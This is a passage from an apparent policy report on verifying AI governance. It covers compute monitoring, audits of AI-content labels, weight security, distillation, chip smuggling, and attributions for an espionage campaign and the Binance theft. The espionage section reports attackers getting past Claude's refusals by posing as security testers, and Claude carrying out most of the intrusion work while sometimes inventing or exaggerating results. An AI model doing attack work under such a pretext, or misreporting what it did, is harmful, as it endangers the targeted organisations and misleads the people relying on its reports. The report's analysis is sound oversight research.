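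These methods are closer to practical use than the training checks, because an inspector can sample a few answers and needs only enough chips to run one copy of the model. Prime Intellect used TOPLOC in 2025 to check work from computers it did not control while training INTELLECT-2, a 32-billion-weight model. A frontier service is much larger and may change its software often, so the checker might need frequent recalibration to avoid falsely accusing an honest provider.

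Zero-knowledge proofs could in principle confirm an answer without revealing the model's weights. Kimpson and colleagues cite a 2026 study in which a "hollow" model passed such a check with little computation. Even a sound proof would show only that the declared work took place, not what else the chips did. It could still support the power calculations, which assume that the declared work ran.

### Prototypes and planned trials

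There are fewer published results on monitors for whole data centres. Baker and colleagues wrote in 2025 that many of the necessary devices had not yet been built or tested under attack. No public experiment appears to have tested network taps on a large cluster, so there is much less evidence on monitoring network traffic than on monitoring power.

Some parts of compute monitoring exist as prototypes. In *Proof of Cloud*, Rezabek (2025) implemented a way to show which data centre is running a confidential workload and tested it on Google Cloud machines with Intel processors. This could help a customer who wants its data to stay in a particular building, but an inspector couldn't use it to learn what the workload is.

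Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* describes a more complete trial. The company would build the monitors, and a government-funded institute would attack them using a test plan that the company could not review beforehand. The institute would publish failures as well as successes. One target is to estimate how much computing an H100 chip does from its power use, to within 10 per cent. On a cluster of 100,000 chips, a 10 per cent error would equal the work of 10,000 chips. The trial would therefore be most valuable for its independent attacks, which most published experiments lack.

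### Whether training compute still tracks risk

Even perfect monitoring would help little if dangerous models no longer required large training runs. Scher and Thiergart write that the size of a training run is only "sometimes" a proxy for risk, and several developments are weakening the link between size and risk.

As training methods improve, a fixed compute threshold starts to miss models it was set to catch. At the rate of improvement RAND reported, a model that once took 10²⁵ operations to train would take well under the European threshold within two years.

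Distillation can save far more compute. If each of the 16 million exchanges that Chinese companies reportedly drew from Claude contained 1,000 tokens, training a model with 100 billion weights once on all of them would take about 10²² operations, a thousandth of the European threshold. The copier would need a capable model to start from, but could download one. Monitoring the copier's chips would therefore be unlikely to reveal the copying, and the provider's account records would be more useful.

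Developers can also divide training among many sites. In 2024 Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion weights, on computers across three continents. The run used one trillion tokens of training text and took about 6 × 10²² operations, less than a hundredth of the European threshold. This shows that training over ordinary internet connections works, but not that anyone could secretly train a frontier model this way. Microsoft's training across distant data centres is much closer to the frontier, but it depends on dedicated fibre that would be hard to hide.

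The growing use of compute after training is harder for monitors to handle. A model can often solve harder problems by reasoning for longer or making many attempts, and none of that compute counts towards its training total. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that the distinction between training and use may stop being a reliable basis for rules.

In the INTELLECT-2 training run, many of the contributing computers only generated answers, which others used to update the model's weights. A detector on a computer that generated answers would correctly classify its chips as running a model, even though they were taking part in training. To recognise the training, an inspector would have to know where the answers went.

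The main reason to monitor computing power is that frontier companies still train with enormous clusters, and the experiments suggest that disguising such work would take a great deal of extra time or compute. Chips are also easier to count than ideas or copied answers. If open-weight models follow the frontier by 3 to 12 months, early notice of a large run could give governments time to test the model and prepare before similar abilities spread.

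The case against monitoring is that it could burden every large data centre and still miss the models most likely to cause harm. Honest operators would have to admit inspectors, protect their secrets and respond to false alarms, but a criminal could run a stolen or downloaded model on a few chips that no proposed scheme would cover.

On present evidence, compute is a reasonable way to identify who might build the next frontier model, but it poorly identifies who already has a dangerous one. This supports using a compute threshold to select large developers for closer examination, and revising it regularly as training becomes more efficient. It doesn't justify treating a model below the threshold as safe, especially when its developer can copy a stronger model or use more compute each time someone runs it.

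## Audits and outside observation of measures in use

Laboratory tests of AI-content labels usually start with a marked file and a working detector. On a social network, a label appears only if the image generator adds a mark, the platform reads it and the app shows the result. Auditors can test this whole process from outside by making AI content, uploading it and checking whether the post is labelled. They can't test a company's security or its use of chips in the same way, so there is much less evidence about either.

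### Uploading marked files to social networks

In October 2025, journalists made a video with Sora, OpenAI's video generator, confirmed that it carried C2PA metadata, and posted it on eight platforms. The Washington Post's *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (2025) reports that all eight stripped the metadata. Only YouTube told users that the clip was synthetic, in a description they had to click to open.

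Indicator, a publication that investigates digital deception, then ran two larger audits. It published 516 AI-generated posts on five platforms that autumn, and in March 2026 it repeated the exercise with more than 200 images and videos from Google, Meta and OpenAI tools. In *Drowning in AI Slop*, Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues (2026) tested four platforms on 21 September 2026, seven weeks after the EU's marking duty began. They made 17 files with ten generators, uploaded them and looked for labels 24 hours later.

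| Audit | Test | Share labelled | Differences between platforms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Post, October 2025 | 1 video on 8 platforms | 1 of 8 | Only YouTube |
| Indicator, October 2025 | 516 posts on 5 platforms | 33% | Best: Pinterest, 55% |
| Indicator, March 2026 | Over 200 items on 5 platforms | No overall figure | Instagram 14%; TikTok about a third; YouTube about half; LinkedIn and Pinterest 67% |
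| Rijsbosch and colleagues, September 2026 | 59 uploads to 4 platforms | 61% | X 41%; TikTok 59%; YouTube 63%; Instagram 82% |

Labelling has probably improved, but the change can't be measured as precisely as the table suggests. Instagram's rise from 14 to 82 per cent comes from two audits that used different generators, and the second had only 17 files. The September test was also too early to show the full effect of the European duty, because generators already on the market had until 2 December to comply.

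Most of the remaining misses in September happened because platforms did not use available detection tools. Of the 23 unlabelled uploads, 18 carried a signal that free tools could read. TikTok lists C2PA metadata among its detection methods but labelled neither of the two OpenAI files, both of which had that metadata, while X lists no method and labelled both files.

Incompatible formats explain some of the misses in March. According to IPTC (2026), Instagram seemed to read IPTC's own metadata field but not C2PA, while LinkedIn did the opposite. Pinterest read both but couldn't interpret the version of C2PA that Google used. IPTC recommends that generators write the information in both formats, which would need no new research. *Governance of AI-Generated Content* (2026) reports that nine platforms say they look for such signals, and these include all five in Indicator's audits.

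Rijsbosch and colleagues also downloaded their posts to see which marks had survived. The platforms had stripped most of the metadata, but Google's and OpenAI's verification tools could still detect the companies' signals. This fits Google's laboratory finding that its image watermark survived everyday changes 99.98 per cent of the time. But only a few of the files carried such a watermark, and nobody had tried to remove it.

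### Labels on posts that people share

Untouched files from well-known generators are the easy case for labelling. To study ordinary posts, Rijsbosch and colleagues collected 10,722 in late August 2026 and examined a random sample of 500 by hand. Four hundred of these came from searches for words such as "flood", "war" and "trump". The researchers identified 43 deepfakes among these 400, and the platforms showed an AI label on 14, or 33 per cent. Because the sample is small, the true rate for such posts could plausibly be from about 20 to 48 per cent.

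People also struggle to recognise good fakes, so the sample probably leaves out the most convincing ones. In five cases the platform had labelled a post as AI although the researchers had found no clear sign of AI in it. The platform may have been wrong, or may have detected a signal that the researchers could not see.

The rate of 33 per cent is well below the 61 per cent for fresh uploads, possibly because some generators never added a mark. *Adoption of Watermarking for Generative AI Systems in Practice* (2025) examined 50 widely used image generators before the European duty began and found that only a few used robust watermarks. Other posts may have lost their marks through editing, reposting or deliberate removal. An auditor who sees only the finished post cannot tell which of these happened.

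If platforms read metadata better, they would recover many of the marks that honest users leave in place, but none that a fraudster has deleted. Deliberate removal is a limit of metadata itself. *From Forensics to Ecosystems* (2026) points out that a platform could catch it only by treating missing metadata as suspicious, and genuine photographs would then need metadata too.

Platforms are trying different ways to fill this gap. X is testing automatic detection (Hutchinson 2026, *X experiments with expanded AI transparency labels*), while Instagram is giving posters more of the responsibility for labelling (Hutchinson 2026, *Instagram expands enforcement of AI content labeling*). Self-declaration works only if posters are willing to disclose their use of AI. Engadget's *Oversight Board says Meta's rules for AI deepfakes* reports that Meta left a fake video of a Scottish politician unlabelled,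 apparently because the person who posted it had not disclosed that it was AI.

*Labelling AI-Generated Content in China* (Qian, 2026) cites tests in which commercial detectors scored 91 per cent on images made entirely by AI but 55 per cent on real images with AI edits. A platform that relied on such a detector would miss many altered photographs and would need an appeals process for people whose genuine work it flagged.

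Partial labelling may also do harm. Rijsbosch and colleagues cite studies in which labels helped people recognise AI content, and others in which labels reduced belief in true claims or made unlabelled fakes more believable. If two-thirds of the deepfakes on sensitive subjects carry no label, the added belief in unlabelled fakes could outweigh the benefit of the labels. Upload audits can't show whether it does, because they measure how often content is labelled, not what viewers believe.

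### China's mandatory labels

China has required AI labels since September 2025. In September 2026 Beijing's regulator reported that 68 companies had labelled 597 billion items when generating them and more than 800 million during distribution, according to MLex's *Douyin, Weibo among 68 Chinese tech companies adopting dual AI labels* (2026). These figures show that companies can apply labels on a large scale, but they do not measure accuracy, because the regulator did not report how many items should have had a label.

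Other official figures show gaps in labelling. People's Daily Online's *China's cyberspace regulator tightens rules on short-form video content labeling* (2026) reports that six video platforms added missing labels to more than 600,000 videos within about a month in early 2026. Some of these labels were for staged or fictional scenes, so the number of AI videos among them is unknown. In April the national regulator penalised those responsible at three ByteDance services, including the image generator Jimeng, for not labelling AI content properly, according to AsiaOne's *China's cyberspace regulator warns ByteDance apps, website over AI-content labelling* (2026).

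Qian still found many clearly AI-generated videos without labels on WeChat and Rednote in early June 2026. She gives no sample size, so her observation does not show how common they are. She also reports that platforms wrongly flagged human writers and artists, and that some artists now stream themselves at work to prove they made their pictures.

Some of the reasons generators leave out visible watermarks are commercial. Jimeng puts visible watermarks on free users' pictures and sells copies without them. Chinese law can allow this if the metadata stays in the file. ByteDance's overseas video service adds no visible watermark by default, and people in China can reach it through a VPN.

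Qian argues that China's system lacks a measurable standard for how well platforms must detect AI content. A regulator could create one by regularly uploading a few thousand marked, edited and genuine files from ordinary accounts and publishing the error rates. Audits in Europe and America have done roughly this on a small scale, but mostly without genuine files, so they provide little evidence of how often platforms wrongly label genuine files as AI-generated.

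### Detectors that companies offer the public

Since 2 August 2026, European and Californian law has also called for public tools that recognise each company's AI content. Indicator and the human rights organisation WITNESS looked for these tools at 13 large providers and ran 243 tests. Seven providers appeared to have no dedicated public detector. Among the other six, only one detector recognised every image from its own company's generator.

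A journalist cannot check for even an excellent watermark without a detector, so a missing detector is clearly a failure of adoption. When a company's detector misses an image from the company's own generator, the cause is less clear, because the generator may not have added the watermark or the detector may not have found it. The company could quickly find out which by checking its records.

Companies may also fear that watermarking will drive away customers. *AI Watermarking* (2026) cites a survey in which 30 per cent of users said they would stop using ChatGPT if OpenAI watermarked its answers. In Google's test of about 20 million Gemini answers, a watermark made no noticeable difference to users' ratings. The two results are compatible, since a student may think a watermarked essay is good and still not want a teacher to be able to trace it.

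### Security claims that outsiders cannot check

Many developers publish safety frameworks that describe how they protect their weights. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* covers 12 companies and identifies weight security as a common element. The frameworks give much less information about whether the protection works.

*AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, an online forum post, gives two examples of companies' claims about their security. Google DeepMind said it had implemented SL2, RAND's security level for stopping professionals who make a moderate effort. xAI said its security could stop a motivated thief who did not work for a state. Neither company justified its claim, and both claims may now be out of date. The post's author believed Google DeepMind but not xAI, though outsiders have little except reputation on which to base such a judgement.

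The leaked rating, which puts OpenAI and Anthropic at or slightly below SL3, is newer and more specific, but outsiders cannot check it either because the assessments behind it are not public.

Independent indexes do not fill the gap. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored 12 companies' frameworks against 65 criteria taken largely from industries such as nuclear power and aviation, and the median score was 18 per cent. That score is poor, but it measures what companies wrote, and their security in practice could be better or worse than their descriptions of it.

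The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using public material and a survey that five of them answered. Anthropic received the highest grade, a C+. None of the indicators is specifically about protecting model weights, so a good grade is weak evidence that a company could prevent their theft. Industry guidance has a similar gap, since the Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Mitigations* (2025), a report from an association of AI companies, excludes organisational security from its scope.

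*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) explains why outside assessments are so limited. Most rely on public information. When a developer does grant more access, it usually does so under a private contract and can influence the timing, scope and publication of the results. The paper proposes four levels of assurance. The first matches the best current practice. The second, the paper's near-term goal for leading developers, would give auditors more confidential information and rely less on the company's word. The top two levels are not yet feasible, and only the highest would let auditors rule out serious deception by the company.

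Some of this secrecy is justified, because a detailed account of a company's defences would help an attacker. Financial auditors examine confidential records and publish only their conclusion. An AI company could likewise let an auditor test its defences and publish the level reached, the date and the kinds of attack tried. The annual audits that Illinois will require from 2028 could include such tests.

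Outsiders can check a few defences directly. For example, any customer can test whether an API still returns the token probabilities that let researchers steal a model's last layer for less than $20. Customers cannot see whether a technician could attach a device to the server's memory, an attack that researchers carried out for less than $1,000.

### Estimating computing power from outside

Large data centres are hard to hide. Satellite images show the buildings, cooling equipment and electrical substations, while permits and grid applications may include a site's expected power use. The research group Epoch AI combines such evidence with company announcements to estimate the capacity of large AI data centres.

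Each step in estimating the number of chips at a site from a photograph adds uncertainty. Suppose the cooling equipment suggests that a site can use 140 megawatts, and each H100 needs 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling. The site could then hold 100,000 chips. If the true power could be 25 per cent above or below the estimate, and each chip might need 1.2 to 1.6 kilowatts, the number could be anywhere from about 66,000 to 146,000.

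That range is narrow enough to show that the site could train a frontier model. At 40 per cent of full speed, 66,000 chips would reach California's threshold of 10²⁶ operations in about 44 days, and 146,000 would reach it in about 20. But the range is far too wide to verify a treaty, since 80,000 chips could go unreported without contradicting the photograph. Not knowing the type of chip makes the estimate of computing power even less certain.

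Smaller sites are harder to identify from outside. On the same assumptions, 5,000 chips need only about 7 megawatts, no more than many ordinary data centres use. A photograph can't show whether a building holds these chips or a bank's servers, or which tenant rents the machines in a shared building. Permits usually state a maximum, which a site may take years to reach, and purchase announcements may come long before delivery.

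Outside observers also cannot see what the chips are doing. The detector tested on a simulated data centre relied on a rhythm of about one second in the power supply, which does not show up in satellite images or annual power figures. The electricity company or the site's owner could record it, so better access would help. But access would not remove the other weakness found in the laboratory, where even exact energy readings left room for a great deal of hidden computing. Remote observation is therefore most useful for deciding which sites to ask about.

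### What incident databases record

Public databases collect reports of harm from AI, mostly from the news, so their entries depend largely on what journalists knew and chose to write. The AI Incident Database, for example, includes the Washington Post's article about its test of Sora. The journalists could name the generator with certainty only because they made the video themselves. A victim who finds a fake of herself online usually doesn't know which generator made it.

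Summaries can also misstate why accounts were removed. OECD's *China Removes 98,000 Accounts for Unlabeled AI-Generated Content* (2026), an incident entry with an AI-written summary, attributes the removal of more than 98,000 accounts to AI-generated videos and other content without proper labels. ECNS's *Chinese 'self-media' accounts penalized for misleading publishing* (2026), which appears to describe the same action, says that the authorities penalised the accounts and lists other offences, such as failing to cite news sources and passing off staged scenes as real. Counting all 98,000 as AI incidents would probably overstate the number by an unknown amount. Neither source names an AI model.

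Databases built from news reports are useful for noticing new kinds of harm but poor for estimating how often a technical measure fails. They miss harms that no journalist covered and may contain several reports of one event. They also seldom contain the logs that attribution methods need.

Learning whether a company fixed a problem is equally hard, since it may do so without announcing it. For instance, several platforms began labelling more AI content after the Washington Post's test, but only new audits showed this. Formal reviews leave a better record. Meta's Oversight Board established that Meta had automatically closed a complaint about a manipulated interview and removed the video only after the Board took up the case.

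Database editors could ask for the model, its version, the evidence for the cause and any later correction, and mark each item as confirmed, suspected or unknown. Developers hold much of this information, so voluntary entries would probably stay incomplete. Europe, California and New York now require confidential incident reports, which could be more informative if regulators publish totals by cause and correction.

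### Laboratory and field results compared

A platform that ignores a mark readable with a free tool only has to install a reader, so funding better watermarks won't help. If a fraudster has deleted the mark, a reader has nothing to detect, and investigators need another technique. For security and compute, outsiders often can't tell whether a measure went unused or was defeated, so the first remedy is to give them access.

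| Measure | Laboratory result | Result in use | What would help most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed metadata | Reliably reveals changes to a signed file | Platforms strip most of it and miss some of what they receive | Adoption: keep the record and read all common formats |
| Google's image watermark | 99.98% found after everyday changes | Still readable after upload in a few files | Larger field tests, including attempts at removal |
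| Detection without marks | Commercial detectors: 91% on AI images, 55% on partly edited ones | Unlabelled fakes and wrongly flagged human work | Better technique, and a way to appeal |
| Protection of weights | Researchers broke some defences cheaply | Security levels claimed or leaked, not publicly confirmed | Audits with confidential access |
| Recognising AI training | 97–98% accuracy on one to eight chips | Outsiders can estimate a site's size but not its use | Access to detailed power or chip readings |
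| Finding the cause of a failure | Exact step found in about half of natural cases | News reports seldom include the necessary logs | Adoption: keep logs and share them with investigators |

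## Documented cases of theft, smuggling and misuse

Outsiders can rarely check in advance how well a company guards its models or a government controls its chip exports. They sometimes learn of a failure afterwards from a leak, court records or the company's own announcement.

### Leaks, insiders and hackers

The two best-known leaks of model weights both began with copies the developer had given out. In February 2023 Meta offered its LLaMA models to researchers who applied for access and accepted a non-commercial licence. About a week later someone posted the weights on an internet forum, and Meta could not get them back. In January 2024 an anonymous user published a model called "miqu" on Hugging Face. Users suspected that it came from the French company Mistral because its answers resembled those of one of Mistral's commercial models. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, soon confirmed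 that an employee of a customer with early access had leaked a compressed, watermarked copy of an older model.

The main safeguard in both cases was the recipient's promise, so the leaks provide little evidence of how well a laboratory's own servers would resist theft. The Mistral case was also a small success for model provenance, because users guessed the source from the model's behaviour within days, although the owner had to confirm it.

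Insiders have also taken information useful for building models. US prosecutors accused Linwei Ding, a Google software engineer, of copying more than 1,000 confidential files to a personal cloud account between May 2022 and May 2023 while secretly working for two companies in China. The files described Google's AI chips and the software that joins thousands of them into one supercomputer. According to The Cipher Brief's *How China Built AI Dominance on Stolen American Silicon*, a colleague scanned Ding's badge at the office to hide his trips to China, and Google detected unauthorised uploads in December 2023. A San Francisco jury convicted him of economic espionage and trade-secret theft in January 2026.

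Google's monitoring caught him, but only about 19 months after he began copying the files. The files were tiny compared with a model's weights, so a limit on outgoing data would not have stopped him. The espionage charges concerned his intent to benefit the Chinese state, and the verdict does not show that the state directed the theft.

OpenAI lost similar knowledge to an outsider in early 2023, when a hacker got into its internal messaging system and copied details of employees' technical discussions. The hacker did not reach the systems where the company builds and stores its models. OpenAI told its staff that April but did not tell the public or the FBI, because it believed that the hacker was a private individual and no customer data had been lost. The New York Times revealed the breach in July 2024.

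There appears to be no publicly known case of a state stealing a frontier laboratory's weights. Google's threat researchers reported in September 2026 that hackers increasingly target proprietary models and source code, according to CNN's *US claims Chinese AI firms are carrying out ‘industrial-scale’ theft*. This is evidence of attempts but doesn't show that anyone obtained a frontier model.

### Distillation by Chinese companies

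Anthropic's February 2026 disclosure attributed more than 13 million of the 16 million exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and about 150,000 to DeepSeek. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, so the customers had to hide their identities and locations, and Anthropic traced them through its own account data. In the same month, OpenAI told a congressional committee that DeepSeek employees had used disguised routes to collect answers from OpenAI's models.

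On 8 September the NSA, CISA and FBI accused six Chinese companies (DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI) of distilling US AI models. According to the agencies' joint notice, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), the companies have taken billions of tokens over millions of requests since at least late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness", and distillation is the core of their development strategy. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) reports the accusation that Z.AI alone had drawn billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 by mid-2026.

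This advisory names the models and skills that DeepSeek and Moonshot allegedly copied, but doesn't give the evidence linking the requests to the two companies. Some of its details are also inconsistent. It dates DeepSeek's copying for its R1 and V3 models to between late 2024 and mid-2025, yet lists Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in September 2025, among the models copied. The agencies may have meant later versions of R1 and V3, but then the dates are wrong. Moonshot's list includes GPT-oss-20b, which OpenAI published for anyone to download. These flaws don't refute the central accusation, which matches what two of the affected companies had reported from their own records, but they make the advisory unreliable on which copied answers were used for which model.

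China's Commerce Ministry called the claims groundless and threatened countermeasures if Washington used them to suppress Chinese companies. It also said that distillation was common practice worldwide, including in the United States, according to AP's *China Hits Back at US Claims of 'Malicious' AI Distillation* (2026). Much of the dispute is therefore about whether the companies had permission to distill the models. In private talks in July, Chinese officials had also defended the technique but said they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft.

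Reuters disclosed those talks in November in *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals*, an investigation published by NDTV and based on more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and other documents. Some of this evidence is easier to check than the advisory because the researchers published it themselves. For example, a team at Shanghai Jiao Tong University described selecting about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and turning them into 10,750 bilingual training examples for an Alibaba model. A set that small would hardly show up among millions of exchanges, so the number of requests is a poor measure of how much a copier gained. An earlier Reuters review of more than 80 papers and patents, published by AsiaOne as *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026), found that Chinese military researchers had also trained systems on the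 outputs of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models.

Reuters also reported disagreement about how much distillation had narrowed the gap between Chinese and American models. A US official said that Washington considers it the main reason the gap has narrowed. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

*United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026) reports an estimate by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, that a roughly sixteenfold American advantage in training compute should give a lead of about 13 months. The actual lead is about 6.5 months, and the institute attributes the difference to distillation.

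This estimate depends heavily on the compute figure. A sixteenfold compute advantage is four doublings, each worth 3.25 months if they all count equally. If Chinese developers had twice as much compute as the institute assumed, the expected lead would be 9.75 months, and distillation would have to account for only half as much. Better Chinese engineering would reduce distillation's share further. The institute's figure is best read as an upper estimate until there is a more accurate chip count.

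### Smuggled chips

American export controls rely on sellers to know their customers and on inspections to confirm where the chips are. The main public cases suggest that smugglers have evaded both.

| Case | What allegedly happened | Safeguard in place | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hao Global, Texas | Exported or tried to export at least $160 million of Nvidia chips | Export declarations | Company and founder pleaded guilty in October 2025 |
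| Three people linked to Supermicro, a server maker | $2.5 billion of servers sold to a company in South-East Asia; $510 million of them reached China | Audits of the buyer | Charged in March 2026 |
| Nine people in Taiwan | 130 servers exported without authorisation; 74 reached China | Export declarations | Accused by the authorities |
| Megaspeed, Singapore | About 50,000 chips imported but missing from Nvidia's count | Inspections by Nvidia | Under investigation; denies wrongdoing |

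The Supermicro and Taiwan figures come from Tom's Hardware's *Mass smuggling of Nvidia AI GPUs could be the underlying cause*. Prosecutors say the Supermicro defendants deceived auditors about which servers were on site. In written testimony to a House committee in 2025, Allen had already described smugglers who passed announced inspections by presenting other machines as the missing ones. Announced inspections therefore mainly catch owners who haven't prepared for them.

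Megaspeed is the most contested case. It had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia catalogued equipment equivalent to about 86,000. The rest could be in China, or they could be in storage or at sites Nvidia never saw. IBTimes UK's *'You Want Us To Believe You're This Naive?'* reports that the Commerce Department began investigating in 2024 and asked for Nvidia's sales records in May 2025. Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed the following month.

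On 3 December 2026 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee, "I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it." He had long denied this, and WKYU's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) describes the statement as his first public acknowledgement. Huang blamed buyers far down the supply chain and said that Nvidia had not knowingly broken the rules. The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026) reports that he said the company had put Megaspeed on its no-sale list after some inspections were blocked, but had found no proof that Megaspeed smuggled chips.

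Huang's testimony confirms that smuggling happens, since Nvidia had strong commercial reasons to keep denying it, but it doesn't establish how much. It also weakens Nvidia's earlier assurances about its own tracking. Senator Elizabeth Warren said that Huang had claimed to have counted every one of Megaspeed's chips (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Huang promised reforms that included wider use of Nvidia's location software, according to Business Today's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang faces bipartisan Senate fury over chip smuggling*.

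### How many chips reached China

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100 chips into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 per cent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central figure would be about a third of China's AI computing power. The report combines two separate estimates.

The first approach starts with the chips that prosecutors and journalists say went missing, discounts doubtful allegations, and adjusts for undetected smuggling. The second estimates how many dealers sell banned chips in China and how many chips each one sells.

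The first estimate depends most on the share of smuggling that investigators detect. Suppose they have reliably identified 100,000 smuggled chips. If they detect 80 per cent of the trade, the total is 125,000, and if they detect 10 per cent, it is a million. Epoch AI considers detection rates from 10 to 80 per cent plausible and takes 25 per cent as its middle value, partly because that is roughly the detection rate for tax evasion. Chip smuggling may be easier or harder to detect than tax evasion, and nobody has the data to say which.

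Two earlier estimates were lower. One is from the think tank CNAS, in *New Paper Warns AI Chip Smuggling to China May Undermine U.S. National* (2025). The other is by an analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk, which also published an estimate of China's total computing power in *How Much Compute Does China Have?*

| Estimate | Period | Central figure | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | About 140,000 chips | 10,000 to several hundred thousand |
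| ChinaTalk | 2024–2025 | 452,000 H100 equivalents | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Epoch AI | 2024–2025 | 660,000 H100 equivalents | 290,000 to 1.6 million |
| SemiAnalysis, a research firm | Up to November 2026 | Over 1.5 gigawatts of chips | None given |

The first three estimates agree fairly well, but they are not independent. ChinaTalk's analyst started from the CNAS figure, and Epoch AI used much of the CNAS method for its dealer estimate. If CNAS misjudged the number of dealers, all three are probably wrong in the same direction.

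SemiAnalysis's figure is hard to compare because it measures electrical power. Tom's Hardware divided it by 700 watts, the rating of a single H200 chip, and got about 2.1 million chips. If the 1.5 gigawatts also includes servers and cooling, at about 1.4 kilowatts per chip, the number is closer to 1.1 million. An H200 calculates about as fast as an H100, so 2.1 million is well above Epoch AI's range, while 1.1 million is within it.

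Trade and purchase records give partial evidence of smuggling. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Smuggling could explain the gap, but trade statistics often disagree for other reasons, such as goods passing through a third country. C4ADS, an American non-profit, looked for individual transactions. It could document only 56 chips, worth $1.7 million, that Chinese universities and research institutes had bought over about half a year, according to Tom's Hardware's *Investigation details how billions' worth of export-restricted Nvidia AI chips are sold*. Records that name the chip are strong evidence of a sale, but most smugglers presumably avoid leaving them.

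### Chips rented abroad

Until the November 2026 licensing rule, Chinese developers could generally rent Nvidia chips in countries such as Malaysia without anyone breaking American export law (The Korea Times, *How China gets the Nvidia chips it needs to develop AI*, 2026). In May 2026, the Carnegie Endowment concluded that Alibaba and ByteDance seemed to have trained their most advanced models mainly this way.

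The scale of China's rental of US compute is even less certain than that of smuggling. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* estimates it at between 670,000 and 9 million H100 equivalents. ChinaTalk's estimate of China's total computing power, including rented chips, is about 2.8 million H100 equivalents, less than a third of that upper limit. Cloud companies could narrow the range considerably by reporting how much compute they rent to Chinese customers.

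A finished model may also contain evidence of which type of chip it was trained on. Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, analysed the published weights of several Chinese models and found traces of training on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which the United States bans from export to China. Fernholz notes in *Export-banned Nvidia chips are behind China’s most powerful AI models* that the chips could have been in a data centre abroad. This kind of analysis can't distinguish a smuggled chip from a rented one, and it works only for companies that publish their weights.

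Fernholz credits Epoch AI with an estimate of about two million smuggled chips in 2024 and 2025, but Epoch AI's report gives a central estimate of 466,000 and an upper limit of about 1.1 million.

### An espionage campaign that outsiders could not check

In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it judged to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude to attack about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies. A few of the attacks succeeded. Anthropic estimated that Claude had done 80 to 90 per cent of the work, with people stepping in for a few key decisions. The attackers had presented the work as legitimate security testing, which got them past Claude's training to refuse such requests. Anthropic noticed the activity in mid-September, closed the accounts and informed the victims.

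Several security researchers objected that the report contained little that others could check. It named no victims, did not set out the evidence for blaming China, and published none of the technical traces, such as server addresses, that other companies could have compared with their own logs. Some critics also doubted that the AI had contributed as much as Anthropic said, and Anthropic acknowledged in the report that Claude had sometimes invented results or exaggerated its findings.

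Anthropic had the transcripts, so its account of what Claude did is fairly credible, though the percentage of the work it attributes to Claude depends on how one counts work. Its identification of the attacker is less credible, because a company sees accounts and behaviour, and a state can make both look like someone else's. Anthropic could have shared its evidence with a few independent investigators without publishing anything useful to other attackers.

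### The Binance theft

On 29 October 2026, hackers stole about $6.3 billion from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange. Investigators quickly named a culprit, but the role of AI remained unclear. The loss was visible almost at once because cryptocurrency transfers appear on a public ledger. But the thieves were still withdrawing money nearly four hours after they started, according to The Straits Times' *Binance hackers used fake job interview in US$6.3 billion attack*.

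Two companies that trace cryptocurrency blamed North Korea for the theft within a day or so. *Cyber Heist* (Yaffe-Bellany and Volz) reports that President Trump, when asked that Friday, said "We don't know". On 31 October the FBI attributed the theft to TraderTraitor, its name for a North Korean hacking operation. *Who Is TraderTraitor?* (IBTimes UK, 2026) reports that the FBI did not identify individuals or establish how the hackers got in. North Korea rejected the accusation.

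The FBI could name a group before anyone had explained the break-in because investigators could compare the trail of the stolen money with earlier thefts. A thief who copied a model's weights would leave no such trail unless he sold the weights or offered the model to customers.

Binance's first report on the theft, on 3 November, described a campaign that began in June and included a fake job interview with an engineer. On 20 October the hackers used that engineer's computer and one of Binance's own AI tools to gain control of two colleagues' machines, according to The Block's *Binance says hackers used fake job interview, internal AI tool* (2026). Experts interviewed the day after the theft for The National's *Binance hack shows AI could make crypto attacks 'more dangerous', analysts warn* (2026) had seen no sign that AI played a part.

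Head Topics' *Binance reports $9 billion North Korea hack involving fake job interviews*, whose headline gives the sum in Australian dollars, points out that Binance did not say what the tool was or how it had helped. According to UA.News' *Expert says Binance’s internal AI was used in hack*, Ori Segal, who runs a security company, argued that the tool was the only new element and that nothing else in the attack needed a language model. Others have cited the theft as a sign that AI is making hackers faster, partly because the thieves moved the money through thousands of transactions in a short time, which an ordinary script could also do.

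To find out how much AI mattered, investigators would need to know whether the hackers could have reached the two machines without the tool. Binance has promised a review by outside security firms, according to ITPro's *Fake interviews, compromised laptops, and dodgy software packages*. Those firms could test this on a copy of Binance's systems.

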